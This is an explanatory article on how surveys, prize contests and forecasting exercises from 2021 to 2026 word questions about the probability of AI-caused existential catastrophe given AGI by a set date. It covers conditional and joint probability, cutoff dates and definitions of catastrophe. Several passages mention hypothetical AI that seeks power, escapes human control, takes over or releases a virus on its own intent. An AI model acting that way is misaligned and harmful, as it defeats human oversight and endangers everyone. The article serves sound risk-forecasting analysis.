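# How surveys, contests and forecasting exercises ask about AI catastrophe risk given when AGI arrives

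## What these questions ask and who has asked them

Since 2021, researchers, grantmakers and forecasting groups have asked experts and other volunteers how likely a catastrophe is to follow if artificial intelligence (AI) reaches some very high level of ability by some date. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work as well as people can. The catastrophe is usually either human extinction or an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Respondents answer with a percentage that applies only if AGI arrives as the question supposes.

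Organisers have written the supposition in quite different ways. Here are three.

- *Conditional on AGI being developed by 2070.* The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023) set this condition in an essay contest, and asked how likely humanity then is to suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of an AGI system.
- *Conditional on AGI arriving between 2030 and 2040.* The forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, put this period and four others to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites.
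- *If AGI is developed on January 1st, 2030.* A LessWrong post of 2023, *Prediction Thread*, asked readers how likely that AGI would be to cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

Someone could answer 20% under one of these wordings, 35% under another and 50% under the last without contradiction. "By 2070" covers AGI arriving at any time up to then, whether in 2030 or 2069. A respondent who thinks a later arrival would leave more time to make AI safe should therefore give a higher figure for New Year's Day 2030 than for "by 2070". The bad outcome also differs between wordings. Humanity surviving forever under the rule of machines would normally count as an existential catastrophe, but it isn't obvious that it would count as an extinction-level one.

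All three wordings are narrower than p(doom), the figure that people in the AI industry quote to each other in conversation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and reported that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A p(doom) generally doesn't specify when AGI arrives, so a listener cannot tell whether someone who gives 10% thinks AGI is nearly certain and fairly safe, or unlikely and deadly.

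### Conditional, joint and unconditional probability

A hypothetical forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures and sorts them by when AGI arrives and whether AI causes an existential catastrophe.

| | Futures | Futures with an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 60 | 12 |
| AGI after 2070 | 30 | 3 |
| No AGI | 10 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 15 |

To find the risk given AGI by 2070, she discards the 40 futures in which AGI comes later or never, and looks only at the 60 that remain. Twelve of those end in catastrophe, so her conditional probability is 12/60, or 20%. Her joint probability, that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows, is 12 out of the full 100, or 12%. Her unconditional probability of an AI catastrophe is 15%, because three of the futures with a later AGI also end badly. (The zero in the "No AGI" row is a simplification, since weaker AI might do great harm as well.)

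In symbols, write A for the arrival of AGI by 2070, C for the catastrophe and a vertical bar for "given". Then

P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20.

The unconditional probability is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each condition: 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.15. The order around the bar matters, because P(C | A) is 20%, while P(A | C), the probability that AGI came by 2070 given that a catastrophe happened, is 0.12/0.15, or 80%.

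A conditional probability doesn't measure how likely its condition is. If the forecaster lowered her probability of AGI by 2070 to 6%, her conditional probability could stay at 20%, while the joint probability would fall from 12% to 1.2%.

Joint and conditional probabilities are easy to confuse in published estimates. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend. His estimate is a joint probability because it includes his uncertainty about whether anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070. He noted that it would be higher if conditioned on the development of sufficiently advanced systems. Answers to Open Philanthropy's contest question are conditional probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with his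 estimate.

### Why ask about timing and danger separately

Two people can give the same overall risk for opposite reasons. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it comes, while Ben gives 20% and 60%. Both have a joint probability of 12%, so a survey that collected only the joint figure would show them in agreement. Yet if AGI arrived well before 2070, and neither had learned anything else, Ana would put the risk at about 15% and Ben at about 60%. Disagreement over the joint figure can also mislead. Someone with a very low figure may already think AGI extremely dangerous but doubt that it is coming, in which case arguments about its dangers would do little to change their estimate.

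Asking separately about when AGI will arrive and how risky it would be affects funders' decisions about what to pay for. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker affiliated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would shift its probabilities, with separate questions on when AGI would come and on the risk if it came by 2070. The fund said it did this because being wrong about AI would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Lifland wanted to know how the risk changes with the date of arrival, which he thought extremely important for prioritizing interventions. Measures that might delay AGI look more attractive if the risk falls steeply with later arrival than if it hardly falls.

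Separating the timing question from the risk question works properly only when their dates match. Open Philanthropy paired a risk question conditioned on AGI arriving by 2070 with a timing question about AGI by 2043, so multiplying the two answers does not give the probability of any defined event. The Future Fund's timing questions concerned 2043 and 2100, which creates the same mismatch. Lifland did better in a reply to his own thread, where he gave an arrival probability and a risk for every period, multiplied each pair, added the products, and checked the sum against his initial overall figure.

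Even when the dates match, a respondent's estimate of the danger still depends partly on when they expect AGI. If the condition is that AGI arrives "by 2070", respondents mostly answer about the decade in which they expect it, which might be the 2030s for one and the 2060s for another. These two may give different conditional answers even if they agree completely about how dangerous AGI would be in any particular year.

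### The parts of the question

Every question of this kind has six parts, although organisers often leave one or two of them unstated.

The *arrival event* is what has to happen for the condition to hold. Most organisers chose AGI, but their definitions differ, and one reader of Lifland's thread asked which definition he was using. Carlsmith chose systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tried a condition with no arrival event. Its standing panel of experts and forecasters estimated the risk if AI progress up to 2030 had been slow, and if it had been rapid.

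The *date format* may be a fixed cutoff, a range of years or an exact date. *Prediction Thread* used an exact date to keep the timing constant while varying other conditions, such as whether a large technology company, the US government or a university team builds the AGI, and whether it does so with current training methods or a new approach.

The definition of *catastrophe* has to cover cause as well as severity. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund counted only catastrophes caused by losing control of AGI. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, used the same 2070 condition but counted existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. Its forecasters, unlike contest entrants, could therefore include a scenario in which a small group uses perfectly obedient AGI to seize permanent power over everyone else.

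The *outcome deadline*, the date by which the catastrophe must have happened, is easy to overlook because the deadline for AGI's arrival can be mistaken for it. Open Philanthropy's essay contest set a deadline of 2070 for AGI but none for the catastrophe. A prospective entrant asked whether each essay should set its own. He planned to use the end of the century, because he thought the judges were unlikely to care about an AGI that goes wrong in 2500. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) counts the deadline from AGI's arrival, so the period covered is the same length whether AGI arrives early or late.

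"Given" can be read in more than one way. In the probability theory sense, the respondent imagines learning that AGI arrived by the stated date and revises her other beliefs to fit. AGI in 2030, for example, would probably mean that research had moved quickly, used methods close to today's, and left safety researchers little time. But she may instead imagine somebody forcing the date while the rest of the world stays as she expected, and the risk could then be quite different. A forecast can also be conditional without using the word "given". Samotsvety's forecasters estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 "barring" a catastrophe before the relevant AI existed, which excludes futures in which, say, an engineered plague happens first. Their AGI forecasts had no such exclusion.

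The *answer scale* includes the numbers respondents can choose from and what they commit to by choosing one. The Future Fund treated its probabilities as fair betting odds, at which it would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against the proposition. *Prediction Thread* had a bar with marks from 10% to 90%, so a respondent who thinks the risk is one in a thousand would find no mark close to her answer.

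### The exercises from 2021 to 2026

- April 2021: Carlsmith's report, with 2070 as the date for the whole argument.
- June to October 2022: the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with questions conditional on AGI in a survey afterwards.
- 9 September 2022: the Samotsvety forecasts, some of them at the request of the FTX Foundation.
- 14 September 2022: Lifland's thread, with five periods of arrival.
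- 23 September 2022: the Future Fund prize.
- 8 October 2022: Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022), also with five periods.
- 27 February 2023: the exact-date questions of *Prediction Thread*.
- Up to 31 May 2023: the Open Philanthropy contest.
- 22 July 2024: the Metaculus question by will_aldred on extinction five years after AGI.
- February 2026: a survey of AI safety leaders before a summit on existential security, with separate questions on risk and on AGI dates.
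- 19 May to 10 June 2026: the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

The last two entries only partly fit the category. The AI safety leaders gave a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and, separately, the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not. Nobody asked them to assume an arrival date, so an analyst can check whether people with early dates also report high risk, but can't tell what any one of them would say if AGI came in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel assumed a pace of progress rather than an arrival date. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an earlier round in which panel members also gave dates for AGI and for the rapid-progress scenario.

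The exercises of 2021 to 2023 were not fully independent of one another. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland was one of Samotsvety's founders, and his thread became the Metaculus question within a month. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the Future Fund announcement, described himself as pretty sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis. FTX went bankrupt before the fund could pay out its prizes, and Open Philanthropy presented its own contest as the "spiritual successor" to the fund's.

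Carlsmith chose the year 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live long enough to see his claims confirmed or falsified. He added that his main arguments did not depend on the relevant systems appearing within any particular period. Samotsvety, the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the survey after the persuasion tournament later used AGI by 2070 as their condition.

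## One cutoff date: risk given AGI by 2070

If a respondent's answers are coherent, her risk given AGI by 2070 is the average of her risks for each arrival year up to 2070, weighted by how likely she thinks each year is.

Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, both put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 40% if AGI arrives before 2040, and at 10% if it arrives from 2040 to 2070. They disagree only about when AGI will arrive.

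| AGI arrives | Risk (both agree) | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 2040 to 2070 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Later or never | | 20% | 50% |

A thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, with three quarters of that probability before 2040. Her answer to the cutoff question is therefore 3/4 × 40% + 1/4 × 10%, or 32.5%. B gives AGI by 2070 a 50% chance, with only a fifth of that probability before 2040, so his answer is 1/5 × 40% + 4/5 × 10%, or 16%. Someone who saw only these two answers would probably conclude that A thinks AGI is about twice as dangerous as B does. The answers differ only because A and B disagree about timing, which the condition "given AGI by 2070" is partly meant to keep out of the risk figures.

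The same calculation works year by year for any cutoff:

R(T) = (sum over t up to T of r(t)f(t)) / F(T)

T is the cutoff year, here 2070, and t is any possible arrival year up to T. The risk curve r(t) is the probability of catastrophe if AGI first arrives in year t. The respondent's probability that AGI first arrives in year t is f(t), and summing f(t) up to the cutoff gives F(T), her probability of AGI by 2070. The numerator is the joint probability of AGI by 2070 and catastrophe. Dividing it by F(T) gives R(T), the conditional probability she should give as her answer.

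Each year's risk has the weight f(t)/F(T), so only the relative sizes of the arrival probabilities matter. Halving both of A's arrival probabilities, to 30% and 10%, would still give an answer of 32.5%. The answer must also lie between the lowest and highest risks on the curve. If the curve is flat, timelines make no difference, and the steeper it is, the more they matter. A drop like the one in the example is realistic. The forecasts on Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) fall from 50% for AGI before 2030 to 16% for the 2040s and 2050s.

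Averaging can also hide a real disagreement. Suppose a third forecaster, C, shares A's timelines but thinks AGI is much less dangerous, with a risk of 20% if it arrives before 2040 and 4% if it arrives later. C's answer is 3/4 × 20% + 1/4 × 4% = 16%. B gives the same answer, even though B thinks AGI is at least twice as dangerous as C does, whenever it arrives.

All of this assumes that respondents average properly, and some probably don't. A respondent might instead report the risk for only the period she thinks most likely. A would then say 40% and B would say 10%, widening the gap between them from 16.5 percentage points to 30.

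### Early and late cutoffs

An organiser can reduce the problem by choosing an earlier cutoff date. To see how much this helps, suppose A and B share the same risk curve as before, but A gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 62% chance by 2043, while B gives 1% and 14%.

| Cutoff | A: chance of AGI by then | A: risk if so | B: chance of AGI by then | B: risk if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
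| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| 2043 | 62% | 39% | 14% | 31% |
| 2070 | 80% | 32.5% | 50% | 16% |

With a 2030 cutoff, the false disagreement disappears, because every arrival date that satisfies the condition carries the same risk. But B now has to reason about a future he thinks has a 1% chance of happening. If AGI arrives by 2030, much of what he believes about AI research must be wrong, and he has to work out which parts before he can estimate the risk. He may do this carelessly or decline to answer.

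Few people object to a 2070 condition, but it covers very different futures. AGI in 2028 would probably come from today's leading companies, using something close to today's methods, under roughly today's laws. Nobody can say which firms or countries would build it in 2065, or what forty more years of safety research and regulation would have achieved. B's 16% averages the risk across both kinds of future, so it is not an estimate for either one.

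A 2043 cutoff is a compromise, but a sceptical group can still consider it early for AGI. *Futures of Intelligence*, a 2026 review of AI forecasts and definitions, reports that a panel of 43 professional superforecasters put the probability of AGI at 12% by 2043 and 40% by 2070. If one person held those two probabilities, 28 of the 40 percentage points would fall between the cutoffs. Her estimate of risk given AGI by 2070 would then give 70% of its weight to cases where AGI arrives after 2043, which an estimate given AGI by 2043 would leave out.

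The Forecasting Research Institute used an early date in another way, by describing a slow and a rapid scenario for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, counting only catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A single question about AGI by 2030 would have produced something like the 10% figure, without the slow scenario for comparison. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which is also the usual reason for expecting r(t) to fall.

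### "By" and "in"

"AGI in 2070" refers to a single point on the risk curve. A and B both put the risk there at 10%, so they would give the same answer to a question worded this way. An answer about "AGI by 2070" averages the risk over all arrival years up to 2070, so 2070 itself has little effect on it. If risk falls with later arrival, the "by" figure is at least as high as the "in" figure for the same year, because the average includes the earlier, more dangerous years. A respondent who reads "by 2070" as "around 2070" will then answer too low.

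Comparing risk figures for different cutoffs can mislead in a similar way. A thinks AGI in the 2050s would be four times safer than AGI in the 2030s, yet her figure falls only from 39% to 32.5% as the cutoff moves from 2043 to 2070. The figure is an average over arrival dates, and most of its weight is before 2040 however late the cutoff. An analyst who also knows her probability of AGI arriving by each cutoff can recover the risk for the years in between by subtraction.

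### How a cutoff ages

The words "by 2070" stay the same from one survey to the next, but what they cover changes, and in two ways.

The first is that years go by without AGI. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, A drops the 20% chance she gave to the years before then, which leaves a 40% chance of AGI in the 2030s and a 20% chance from 2040 to 2070. Her risk estimate becomes 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10%, or 30%. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040 either, only the safer period is left, and her estimate falls to 10%, the same as B's. This assumes she doesn't change her mind about the danger in any particular year. In reality, what she learned in those years, about safety research for instance, might change her mind. A series of surveys with the same cutoff could therefore show risk estimates falling by two thirds even if nobody came to think that AGI arriving in a given year would be any safer.

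The second effect is that people come to expect AGI sooner, which pushes answers up. If B adopted A's timelines, his answer would rise from 16% to 32.5%, again with no change in how dangerous he thinks AGI would be. This effect has probably been the stronger of the two since 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

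Some forecasters now expect AGI so soon that a 2070 cutoff excludes almost none of the arrival dates they consider plausible. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group also thought a "superhuman AI researcher" was likely to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than do without it. Less than three months earlier, the member with the shortest timelines had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest influence on the revision was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate.

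Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Counting from late 2026, a 2070 cutoff allows 43 years for AGI to arrive, compared with the three years at most that he expects.

For people who think AGI is very likely by 2070, the risk given AGI by then is close to their overall estimate of AI risk. If F(T) is the probability they give to AGI by the cutoff T, their overall estimate is F(T) times the risk given AGI by T, plus 1 − F(T) times the risk otherwise. The two figures therefore can't differ by more than 1 − F(T). For someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2070, that is five percentage points, so an analyst learns almost nothing more by adding the condition to a plain question about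 AI catastrophe.

It is less clear how many people are in that position. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their dates are conditional forecasts too. Anyone who thinks a long pause is possible would need to move some probability to later years before using them as f(t). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions to METR's estimate, Mowshowitz (2026) put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He noted that many sceptics remain, and that people who quote timelines are often dating different events, from the automation of AI research to a visible AI takeover.

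The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was much more cautious in April and May 2026, before the METR estimate appeared. It considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those years, though this treats the medians as one person's beliefs, which is only approximately right. For a forecaster with these probabilities, the condition "AGI by 2070" excludes roughly a third of possible futures, more than half of which have no AGI this century.

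With these arrival probabilities and the risk curve that A and B share, the risk given AGI by 2065 is (20 × 40% + 40 × 10%) / 60, or 20%. Someone with the same curve who is certain that AGI will arrive before 2040 would say 40%. On a curve this steep, differences in timelines among well-informed people in 2026 are enough on their own to double the answer.

The definition of AGI also matters here. *Futures of Intelligence* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Only the first date falls before a 2070 cutoff.

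### Why use a cutoff at all

A cutoff question takes one sentence to ask and one number to answer, and respondents don't need to have thought about AGI decade by decade. Splitting the same period into five shorter ones would produce more informative answers from people with a worked-out view of each, but others might make up a smooth decline because the layout seems to call for it. Deadlines are also familiar from ordinary life, and most people can easily accept the condition when the deadline is late.

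Reusing a date also makes comparison easier. Several of the exercises since 2022 share the 2070 condition, so a reader can compare their figures without first converting one period into another. But the figures still depend on each group's own AGI timelines, and the exercises define catastrophe differently.

A stronger defence of the single cutoff is that a funder deciding what to support today doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so an average over the possible dates is close to what it needs. The funder can multiply R(T) by its probability of AGI by T to get the joint probability.

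That reasoning is sound if both numbers come from the same person, but it fails when a funder takes the risk figure from someone with different timelines. If B ran a fund and relied on A's 32.5%, he would multiply it by his own 50% and get a joint probability of about 16%. But his own arrival probabilities, combined with the risk curve he and A agree on, give 8%. To use A's advice properly, he would need her risk estimate for each arrival period, which he could then weight by his own timelines.

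## The Future Fund prize and the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest

When the Future Fund opened its competition in September 2022, it published three probabilities from Nick Beckstead, who noted that his colleagues and the fund's donors did not necessarily share them.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given AGI by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
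| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund offered these sums to anyone whose published analysis moved its probabilities that far. It set no upper threshold for AGI by 2100, presumably because raising its estimate from 60% to 90% would have changed few of its grants.

The fund could award the prizes before AGI arrived, because entrants had to persuade its staff, who judged at their own discretion and warned that they would not read everything. There were smaller prizes for work that crossed no threshold, including $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position. To check its own fairness, the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused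 someone one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that person at least $200,000, with a limit of one such award per question.

Entrants could win the same money with weaker evidence if they argued that AGI was safer than Beckstead thought, rather than more dangerous. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a proposition, meaning its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A risk of 15% is odds of 15 to 85. Lowering it to 7% required evidence strong enough to divide those odds by 2.3, while raising it to 35% required multiplying them by 3. For the $1.5 million prize, the factors were 5.7 downwards and 17 upwards. The fund had chosen positions that would significantly alter its thinking about AI, and there is no reason why these should be equally far away in odds.

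Thresholds also make the reward depend on the order of entries. If two essays each move the judges halfway to 35%, perhaps only the second wins. If one essay moves them up and another moves them back, perhaps neither wins. One commenter proposed paying for every shift in proportion to its size. Another replied that a shift a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a funder, because it redirects a tenth as much money and improves the use of that money by a tenth as much. That argument supports paying mainly for large shifts, although the reward would still depend on the order of entries.

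Several would-be entrants made the more practical complaint that they didn't know why Beckstead believed what he did, so they couldn't tell which arguments might change his mind. On the risk question he had mostly pointed to Carlsmith's report, though he thought its final estimate was "perhaps somewhat low".

### When a catastrophe counts as the arrival of AGI

Beckstead defined AGI by its effects. He asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Under his definition, AGI arrives once AI systems transform the world as profoundly as they would in that scenario, even if they can't do every job. AI that caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's future would also automatically count as AGI.

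That addition makes the condition and the outcome overlap, which raises the conditional risk. Suppose 40 of 100 possible futures contain economically transformative AGI by 2070, and 6 of those 40 end in catastrophe. The risk given AGI is then 15%. Suppose also that in 2 other futures, an AI that cannot yet do most jobs escapes control and wipes out humanity before 2070. Beckstead's definition counts those 2 futures as containing AGI, so the risk becomes 8/42, or 19%.

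Beckstead later narrowed the rule when a commenter on the Future Fund announcement asked about a person who uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. He said this would not count as AGI. He would probably count an AI that formed the intention itself, then developed and released the virus without human direction, even if it couldn't yet match the economic output of full automation.

### From the Future Fund to Open Philanthropy

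The competition was due to run until 23 December. In November FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) described having already spent a couple of weeks on the arguments, with five more planned, and asked whether another funder would step in.

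Eight days later one did. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a replacement, and an update to the post opened it to work published after 23 September 2022, the date of the Future Fund's announcement. The full contest followed in March 2023. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on one of two questions:

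1. How probable is it that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
2. Conditional on AGI by 2070, how probable is it that humanity "will suffer an existential catastrophe due to loss of control" of such a system?

Open Philanthropy defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. It called the concept notoriously thorny, said its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, and welcomed essays about related ideas such as transformative AI. Even read strictly, its definition differs from Beckstead's for the Future Fund, because AI that companies could train to do nearly every job but hadn't yet put to work would satisfy only Open Philanthropy's. If adoption takes years, AGI would arrive earlier under Open Philanthropy's definition than under the Future Fund's.

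The prizes were much smaller, totalling $225,000, with two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The organisers also dropped the thresholds. An essay could win by changing a panelist's central estimate or the shape of their probability distribution, clarifying a concept, or identifying where further research would be valuable. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* required judges to score each essay from 0 to 10 on two criteria. How far the essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about AGI by 2043 or about "the threat that AGI systems might pose" counted for 67% of the score, and how far it clarified the concepts involved counted for 33%. An essay that changed nobody's mind could therefore still score up to 3.3 out of 10.

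The first criterion mentions 2043 but not 2070. A judge could therefore reward an essay for changing her view of the danger in general, even if the essay had nothing to do with AGI arriving by 2070. That was probably good for the contest, since an argument about how AI systems learn may be valuable without depending on any date. But it also means an essay on the second question could win without answering that question.

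The panel consisted of Open Philanthropy employees from its global health and longtermist teams. The organisers kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't write to suit one panellist's known opinions. They published only the range of the panel's views, which was about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The first range matches the Future Fund's lower and upper thresholds, and the second is wider than the fund's 7% to 35%. Colleagues at one organisation therefore already disagreed by more than the shifts for which the Future Fund had offered half a million dollars. Some of the spread on risk may come from different timelines, but outsiders can't check this because the organisers didn't say which arrival estimate went with which risk estimate.

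One commenter asked for judges from outside Open Philanthropy, arguing that a like-minded panel would mostly confirm its own views. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and said the organisers had considered outside judges. They decided against them because the contest aimed to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and an outsider could hardly report whether that thinking had changed.

### What the mismatched dates allow

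Open Philanthropy asked for the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Because the dates differ, someone who answers 20% and 15% has only placed the joint probability of AGI by 2070 and a catastrophe between 3% and 15%. The lower bound is 20% × 15%, since AGI by 2070 is at least as likely as AGI by 2043. The upper bound applies if she is certain that AGI will arrive by 2070.

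The Future Fund's third question narrows this range. Beckstead gave AGI by 2100 a probability of 60%. AGI by 2070 can't be more likely than that, so his joint probability was at most 60% × 15%, or 9%. Open Philanthropy dropped the question about 2100, so this upper limit can't be calculated for its contest.

Someone later turned the Future Fund's numbers into a single estimate. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared forecasts of AI risk from the institute's 2022 tournament with figures from elsewhere. She needed a probability of AGI by 2070 and got one by drawing a straight line between Beckstead's two arrival estimates. His probability rises by 40 percentage points over the 57 years from 2043 to 2100, and 27 of those years fall before 2070:

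20% + 40% × 27/57 = 38.95%.

Multiplying this by the 15% risk gives 5.8%.

The straight line is a reasonable guess. Beckstead had described his own arrival distribution as roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much probability per year at the time as at the end of the century. If the yearly probability falls steadily by half between late 2022 and 2100 and adds up to 60%, the total is 19.6% by 2043, almost exactly his published figure, and about 41% by 2070. The joint probability is then 6.2% instead of 5.8%.

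A bigger problem is that Hadshar's comparison labels the estimate "Future Fund, 2070, 5.8%" and lists it near Carlsmith's 5% for 2070, although the date means something different in each. Carlsmith's figure is the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, whereas the Future Fund's requires only that AGI arrive by then and includes catastrophes at any time afterwards. If every catastrophe came ten years after AGI, only arrivals by 2060 could cause one by 2070. On the same straight line, AGI by 2060 has a probability of 31.9%, which gives a risk by 2070 of 4.8%. With a delay of twenty years, the risk is 3.7%. Beckstead's numbers therefore imply a 5.8% risk of catastrophe by 2070 only if catastrophe follows AGI almost at once, and a lower risk otherwise. The 5.8% is also too low as an estimate of the total risk from AGI, because it leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070.

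The estimate also appears in a row for extinction risk, alongside the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100. Beckstead's figure is about fifteen times as high, but it includes futures in which humanity survives with its potential drastically reduced, and it has no 2100 deadline. A careful reader can discover most of this from Hadshar's footnotes, which quote the fund's wording and state the straight-line assumption, but not from the table alone.

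A second converted figure, 1.4%, is called the fund's "lower prize threshold". It combines the lower thresholds for all three questions. The thresholds of 10% for AGI by 2043 and 30% by 2100 give 19.47% by 2070, and multiplying that by the 7% threshold for risk given AGI gives 1.4%. But an entrant could win $500,000 by moving just one of the three probabilities. Lowering only the risk given AGI to 7% would have left a joint probability of 2.7%, about twice as high.

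### No deadline for the catastrophe

Open Philanthropy's wording has the same gap, since "will suffer" sets no deadline. One prospective entrant sensibly planned to count catastrophes up to the end of the century, but this gives AGI more time to cause one if it arrives earlier. AGI arriving in 2030 would have 70 years to cause a catastrophe that counts, while AGI arriving in 2069 would have 31. An essay using this deadline could therefore show risk falling with later arrival even if the danger were the same in every year.

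How much the deadline matters depends on how quickly the respondent expects things to go wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about this in a survey after its tournament, using the Future Fund's description of AGI. As Hadshar reports, respondents assumed that AGI had arisen by 2070 and gave a probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The median superforecaster, among 78, went from 1% to 3%. The median expert, among 23, went only from 6% to 7%. So an unstated deadline could change a typical superforecaster's answer threefold and hardly affect a typical expert's. It would also change how far apart the two groups seem to be, from a factor of six at the earlier deadline to little more than two at the later one. (The survey question asked about human extinction without naming a cause, although the comparison treats the answers as AI risk.)

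### Which catastrophes count

The Future Fund's risk question covered only loss of control, although the announcement also described the danger that whoever had the best AI might gain enormous power and misuse it. One reader said he would compete only if he could instead estimate the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power.

Even for loss of control, it was unclear which outcomes counted. Lifland asked Beckstead about two cases. In the first, AGI leaves people with a future that is great by today's standards but achieves 1% or less of what humanity could have achieved. In the second, AGI faithfully follows someone's values, and the future is worthless or worse because those values contained a mistake, such as giving no weight to animal suffering. Beckstead counted the first but not the second, though he said the second would be "a really big deal".

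Schukraft was more permissive when a reader raised nearly the same issue about Open Philanthropy's question. The reader thought of existential catastrophes as things like near-term extinction, not as a future substantially worse than it might have been. Schukraft replied that it was debatable whether humanity's failure to make good use of the cosmos's resources would be an existential catastrophe, and that entrants could write about more recognisable ones if they preferred, such as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or dystopia. He also accepted scenarios in which humanity loses control to many AGI systems collectively rather than to a single one.

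Suppose an entrant gives a 5% chance of extinction and a further 20% chance of a pleasant but stunted future, both through loss of control. She would have to answer 25% under Beckstead's ruling, but could defend either 5% or 25% under Schukraft's. This flexibility does little harm in an essay contest, where she can explain which she means, but it would matter a great deal in a survey that collected only the number.

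The words "due to" are also open to abuse. A commenter on the Future Fund's post argued that AGI would probably be involved in military intelligence and weapons systems. It would then be among the causes of almost any later nuclear war, even one that would have happened anyway. He suggested asking how much AGI changes the chance of extinction, or at least specifying what kind of causation counts, and promised to exploit the loophole in his entry otherwise.

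### A risk that depends on the answer

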